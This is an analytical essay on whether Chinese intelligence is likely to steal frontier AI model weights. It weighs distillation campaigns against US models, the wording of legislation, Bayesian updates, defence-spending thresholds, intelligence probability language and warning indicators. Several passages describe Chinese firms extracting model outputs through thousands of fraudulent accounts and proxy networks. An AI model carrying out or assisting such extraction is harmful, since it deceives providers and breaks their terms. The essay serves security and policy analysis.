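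The case for this view is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Six companies did much the same thing in the same two years, the government probably knew, and the results help the government compete with the United States. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support national intelligence work. An American official deciding whether to restrict these companies may reasonably care more about who benefits from their conduct than about who ordered it.

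The similarities are weak evidence of a plan, though. The six companies are rivals that are all short of chips, and distillation is a cheap way for each of them to ease the shortage. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies distil because the expected cost is trivial compared with the value of what they get. If so, each would do it without being told to. Their methods may look alike because they buy access from the same sort of supplier. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation mixed in among unrelated customers' requests. The state could require a company's help under the 2017 law, but concluding that it did would again be inferring intent from capability. Proof that the companies had pooled their distilled data on a ministry's instructions would be much better evidence of a single campaign.

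The word "theft" makes the disagreement harder to settle. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks" and list those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, was more exact when he testified to a House committee that month. He called distillation an attack, but the conduct he described was Chinese developers creating fraudulent accounts and violating the companies' terms of service. Anthropic's post calls the extraction illicit and never uses the word "theft".

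American law supports each side in part. Breaking terms of service is ordinarily a breach of contract, and developers generally let customers own the outputs they receive but forbid them to train competing models on those outputs. Under the federal trade secrets statute, reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) is not an improper way to learn a secret, but misrepresentation is, and opening thousands of accounts under false names involves misrepresentation. A court might therefore treat a campaign of fraudulent accounts very differently from a paying customer who studies the answers. The agencies themselves accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique", and CyberScoop notes that the American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work.

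A forecaster doesn't need to settle the legal question, but does need to avoid using "steal" in two senses, as in "China has been stealing American models since 2024, so it will steal the weights next." The premise is about companies that used accounts to collect answers, while the conclusion is about a state that breaks into a network or recruits an insider to copy files. Someone who shares a streaming password is not much more likely than anyone else to burgle the studio, because burglary takes different skills and carries far worse penalties.

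The distillation record is still relevant, even though distillation is not theft of weights. The Chinese companies involved deceived their suppliers for years and continued after the suppliers complained in public. They would probably accept stolen weights if offered them with little risk of discovery. An intelligence service that stole a model would therefore be more likely to find willing users for it, which slightly raises the value of the theft.

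### What the lack of a public case shows

None of these accusations involves anyone working for China copying a frontier model's weights or getting far enough into a developer's network to try. How reassuring this is depends on how often such an operation would become public.

Companies do not always disclose break-ins. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public or the FBI. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Outsiders learned of the break-in more than a year later, and only because people talked to a reporter.

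Developers also have more reason to publicise distillation than the theft of model weights. Reporting fraudulent customers supports their case for chip controls and government help, whereas reporting a theft would embarrass them and might frighten investors. Intelligence agencies have their usual reasons for secrecy. The public record therefore probably overstates distillation's share of China's effort, though we cannot tell by how much.

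The lack of a public case is some evidence against the claim that states regularly steal leading models' weights, but almost none against the claim that it has happened once. Suppose that any given theft has a 5 percent chance of becoming public within two years. The chance of hearing nothing in that time would be 95 percent if there had been one theft, and about 36 percent if there had been twenty, each with an independent chance of coming to light. Someone who initially thought one theft as likely as none should therefore lower its probability from 50 percent to about 49, while someone who thought twenty as likely as none should go from 50 to about 26.

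The distillation is also evidence against the stronger claim that Chinese intelligence regularly steals model weights and passes them to these companies. Moonshot went to some trouble to extract data from Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Companies that already had those models' weights could have generated the same answers on their own machines, without fraudulent accounts or the risk of a ban. Suppose that heavy distillation had a 0.3 chance of occurring if regular theft and sharing took place, and a 0.9 chance if it did not. An analyst who began with a 0.3 probability of regular theft and sharing should then lower it to about 0.13.

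This does not apply if the thieves kept the weights for themselves, as an intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking might well do. The companies would then go on distilling as before, and we could not infer from their conduct whether the service had the weights.

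## Planning against capability while stating intent separately

A company that holds a frontier model has to choose its defences before it can know whether Chinese intelligence has decided to steal the model. Security engineers usually advise planning for what an attacker could do, whatever the attacker intends. This is mostly good advice for defence, and following it does not require predicting that anyone will attack.

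### Why not wait for evidence of intent

Leaders can order a theft quickly, but a company may need years to prepare for one. SecurityWeek, covering RAND's first study in 2024, reported that some of the necessary measures could take five years to implement. These include hardware that decrypts model weights only inside itself, and isolated networks for training and research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that only run finished models, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A company cannot add all this in the month after a warning. The think tank IFP judged in 2025 that the United States would still be years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its national security depended on doing so tomorrow.

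A theft of weights is also hard to undo. The company cannot cancel the weights as it would a stolen password, and the thief may have copied them many times. The harm may fade as better models appear and the stolen one loses value, but perhaps too slowly to help if the thief uses it for hacking in the first few months.

Waiting for proof of intent may also mean waiting for the theft. The clearest public evidence of intent would be an intruder in the systems where the company stores its model, and by then the intruder might be hours from copying the files out. If the theft succeeded, the company might learn of it only afterwards, or never.

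### The defender's threshold

Whether a defence is worth buying depends on the loss it can be expected to prevent:

Defend if P(attempt) × reduction in the chance of success × loss > cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of a model would cause $100 billion of harm, and that a $1 billion security programme would cut an attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. If an attempt were certain, the programme would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm. It is therefore worth its cost whenever the chance of an attempt is above 2 percent.

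An executive who puts the chance at 3 percent should pay, since the expected saving is $1.5 billion, but she also thinks there will probably be no attempt. If she tells her board that "China will steal our weights", she contradicts her own estimate and adds nothing to the case for spending. She also gives the board a reason to cancel the programme after a few years without an attempt, even though she expected none.

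The 2 percent covers the whole life of the defence and every attacker it would stop. If the defence lasts five years, a steady 0.4 percent a year is enough. So is a 0.5 percent chance from each of five states over the whole period, which comes to about 2.5 percent if they act independently, even though each state is unlikely to attack. An engineer can therefore do a lot of work without settling who the enemy is. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation on protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state, starts from the losses the owner must avoid and treats "threat first" thinking as a matter of tactics.

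The threshold depends heavily on the other figures. If the programme would cut the chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.7, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The threshold also depends on whose loss is counted. A company that would bear only $5 billion of the harm has a threshold of 40 percent, so it may reasonably decline a defence that its country badly needs. RAND researchers who studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that oversight bodies had introduced the rules because they thought market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

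A company can also buy part of a defence now and the rest later. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote a standard for RAND's highest security level, want developers to be able to reach that level within six months of choosing to. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that China's interest in its model will grow sharply. If the chance of an attempt is 10 percent when interest grows and zero otherwise, the overall chance is 1 percent, too low to justify spending the full $1 billion. But the company could spend $200 million now on the parts that take longest, and the other $800 million only if it sees China's interest grow. The expected cost is then $280 million and the expected saving is $500 million, provided that the company finishes before the attempt.

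If the company would miss the change half the time, the plan saves $250 million at an expected cost of $240 million, for a net gain of only $10 million. Good evidence about intent is therefore worth a lot of money even to a company that plans against capability.

### Where the rule stops

Some planners skip the estimate of intent and treat an attempt as certain. The $1 billion programme would then be worthwhile against any capable state, including close allies, if the loss was above $2 billion. Betts pointed out this absurdity using the example of British and French missiles. Very large losses have nearly the same effect. If someone values the loss at $10 trillion, the threshold falls to a 0.02 percent chance of an attempt, which nobody can tell from a 0.002 percent chance. The planner then has to compare defences with each other by how much expected loss each prevents per dollar.

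The $1 billion also leaves out costs outside the security team's budget. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, warns that monitoring methods that work on ordinary company networks may not be feasible at the speeds AI systems require, and that containing an intrusion can mean losing computing time. If the programme slows research enough to cost another $1 billion, the threshold doubles to 4 percent.

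The harm done by suspecting staff is harder to estimate. Suppose that 5 of a company's 1,000 researchers pass secrets to a foreign state, the same share that Dean assumed. A screening programme that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 4 spies and about 50 innocent people. If the screeners treat Chinese birth or ancestry as suspicious, most of the 50 will be Chinese or Chinese American. Some may leave, and a few may take what they know to China. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses before a House committee in June again cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Unlike security controls that apply to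 everyone, a measure aimed at one country's citizens requires an estimate specific to that country, and probably a much better one than anybody has.

Planning against capability is least suited to decisions about harming the other side. Securing a project against theft does not harm a rival who never meant to steal from it, but sabotaging the rival's own project does, and may give the rival the intent that the saboteur assumed. Harris and Harris want an American superintelligence project to be part of an offensive counterintelligence effort from the start, one that disrupts similar projects by adversaries. Suppose such operations cut the chance that an attempted Chinese theft would succeed from 80 to 60 percent, but also convinced China's leaders that they were in an open fight, which raised the chance of an attempt from 2 to 20 percent. The risk of a successful theft would rise from 1.6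 to 12 percent.

Racing has a similar problem. If a government speeds up its AI development because it assumes a rival will steal its models or race it, it widens the gap between the two countries' models, which makes theft more attractive to the rival. Retaliation also requires evidence of what was done and who did it.

This doesn't rule out offensive action, but officials who propose it need evidence of conduct or intent, and a 2 percent chance of an attempt is far from sufficient. When the FBI broke up Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers, it was responding to intrusions that had already happened.

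### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

American intelligence analysts have official rules for stating such estimates. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives each of seven phrases a range of probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
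| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The 2 percent threshold falls within the range covered by "almost no chance". An analyst could correctly use that phrase for a 1 percent chance, at which the company should not spend the money, and for a 4 percent chance, at which it should, so the company needs a numerical estimate to make this decision.

Under the directive, analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst can be highly confident, for example, that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change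 the judgment. The directive has no rule about separating capability from intent, but an analyst who followed it could hardly write "China will steal the weights" without stating and defending the assumption that China will try.

Confidence levels have worked badly in practice. NIU (2024), the intelligence agencies' own university, found that agencies define them differently and that they confuse both analysts and readers. Likelihood and confidence are also less separate than the directive suggests, because an analyst with poor evidence should not call an event almost certain. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then that he has low confidence in this judgment.

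Analysts sometimes state their confidence in a judgment but not its likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell how likely each agency thought this was.

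The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a clearer approach four decades earlier. In January 1976 it began putting percentages in two of its major product lines, according to an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It also used letters to show how much the analyst trusted the sources, according to NIU. The agency later dropped the scheme.

### Whether numbers help

Vague wording has misled readers even when the stakes were high. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

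*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether adding numbers to probability phrases helps readers understand them. The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read sentences from American intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought each phrase meant. When they saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the directive's by 32 percent on average. When the percentages followed the phrase in brackets, the overlap was 66 percent. Linking to a table, or showing the numbers only when the mouse pointer was over the phrase, helped much less. The numbers therefore belong in the sentence, although the experiment measured only whether readers understood the writer, not whether the writer was right.

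Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost with vaguer language by rounding 888,328 forecasts that volunteers had made in a tournament on world events. Rounding to the directive's seven ranges made the average error score only 0.7 percent worse. Rounding to three levels, as with low, moderate and high confidence, made it 11.8 percent worse, and rounding to two, which is roughly all that "we assess" conveys, made it 31.4 percent worse. The best forecasters' scores worsened much more in each case. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days ahead, so the results may not apply to a warning about the next five years.

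The same tournament suggests that practice in judging probabilities is worthwhile. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to teams, and gave some an hour's training in base rates and common biases. Trained forecasters in teams had an error score 28 percent lower than untrained ones working alone. The benefit of reading other people's analysis is less clear. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that reading analysis reports did not, on average, make readers' forecasts more accurate.

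### Competing hypotheses and separate scores

Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes an eight-step method for weighing explanations. The main step is to make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Here the explanations might be that China has decided to steal a company's model weights, that its services are collecting whatever access they can get, or that it is content with distillation and its own models. The analyst marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, drops evidence that fits them all (such as China's large hacking force), and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

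Later experiments have mostly failed to support Heuer's claim that this is a "proven process". In one, fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man in an invented case belonged to each of four tribes. They had twelve clues and knew how common each was in every tribe. Half of the analysts had just learned Heuer's method and had to use it. Their estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the other half, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. A later review of six experiments found little or no overall benefit from the method, and possibly some harm.

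Judging a foreign government's plans is very different from solving a puzzle with known probabilities, so the method might still help analysts notice an explanation they had ignored. It should not make anyone more confident in the resulting number.

Two simpler steps did improve the British analysts' answers. Most had given four probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. Adjusting these to total 100 cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging all fifty analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three analysts, partly because averaging cancels out extreme answers. An agency could easily average three analysts' separate estimates of the chance that China will attempt a theft.

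Other methods score capability and intent on separate axes. Piazza's *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments*, a presentation for the SANS training institute, proposes a "Threat Box" that rates each adversary separately for espionage, destruction, disruption and crime. Intent runs from 1, for an attacker who will take any target, to 5, for one who wants something that only this target has. The analyst then subtracts up to 2 points if good relations or economic ties might hold the attacker back. Capability also runs from 1 to 5, and the analyst subtracts up to 2 points if the attacker uses common tools. Piazza wants analysts to work from evidence and avoid mirror-imaging, the "if I was a bad guy" approach.

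The Threat Box makes it harder to present a guess about intent as a statement about capability, but its two axes are not fully separate. The intent score can reflect interest alone. A frontier model's weights exist mainly on its developer's systems, so any state that might want them scores 5 for intent, even if nobody there has considered stealing them. The top capability score requires significant evidence that the adversary has done this kind of thing before, so a very skilled service that has always held back would score too low. Piazza applied the method to three invented organisations and did not test whether it improves forecasts.

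Kolva, Ante and Folk (2023) make a related proposal in *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks*, a paper for MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government. They want warning indicators that distinguish attackers by purpose. Their example is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, after which Americans rushed to buy fuel. The attackers wanted money, but terrorists who wanted panic could have used much the same tools, and the government would have needed to respond very differently. Kolva and colleagues leave the indicators for others to develop and offer no evidence that such warnings would be accurate.

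### Rewriting "China will steal frontier weights"

The sentence leaves out who in China would act, which company would lose its model, when, and how likely any of it is. The version below is for an imagined American company that does not release its best model to the public. The percentages are illustrative judgments based on public evidence, and someone with secret information might choose very different ones.

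| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Capability | If a Chinese intelligence service mounted a well-resourced operation against this company, it would be likely (55–80%) to copy the weights. |
| Opportunity | The company does not yet have defences that could reliably stop such an operation, and many employees can work with the weights. |
| Intent | Chinese services would very likely (80–95%) take the weights if they could do so cheaply and safely. They are unlikely (20–45%) to mount a well-resourced operation to get them. No public evidence shows an order to do so. |
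| Time frame | These judgments cover 2027. |
| Confidence | Confidence in the capability judgment is moderate, because specialists agree that defences are weak but disagree about the most capable attackers. Confidence in the intent judgment is low, because the public evidence is mostly about other technology and other ways of acquiring AI. |

The opportunity statement has fairly good support. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced states, which it says "may seek" to steal from them or sabotage them. "May" is the right word because the finding is about the data centres' security and doesn't establish what states intend. The intent statement has much weaker support. The September advisory on distillation is some evidence of interest, but little evidence of a planned operation against stored weights.

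If the chance of an attempt is 30 percent and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 60 percent, the chance of a theft in 2027 is 18 percent, which is "very unlikely" in the directive's terms. But the 30 percent chance of an attempt is fifteen times the threshold in the earlier example, so on those figures the company should buy the defence.

The analyst should also write down in advance what would change the 30 percent, so that he cannot later fit whatever happens to his existing view. Five candidates are:

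| Event | Chance of an attempt moves from 30% to about |
|---|---|
| Investigators find a tool written for the company's weight storage and trace it to a Chinese state group | 80% |
| A Chinese intelligence officer cultivates an employee who can reach the weights | 70% |
| The company withholds a new model that is far ahead of China's best at hacking | 40% |
| A year of close monitoring finds no probing of the storage systems | 18% |
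| A Chinese developer releases a model about as good at hacking | 15% |

The figure for the tool is based on the assumption, used in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, that such a tool is ten times as likely to turn up if China intends a theft as if it does not. The assumed ratio for the approach to an employee is five, because officers cultivate people for many reasons. The figure for a quiet year is based on the assumption that monitoring would reveal half of real preparations. The figures for the two events involving new models are guesses, because those events would change China's reasons to steal without revealing a decision.

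The list does not include news that China had trained another thousand hackers, because that news would affect the capability statement but hardly change the assessment of intent.

A public statement can be a weak indicator of intent. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. His ministry might well carry out a theft, and he evidently understands what these models can do. But he would have written much the same article if he only wanted China to improve its defences, so it might raise the estimate from 30 to 33 percent.

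The company's staff would probably notice probing, or an odd approach to a colleague, before any agency did. Unless the company reports these signs, the government's estimate of intent will be out of date when it matters most.
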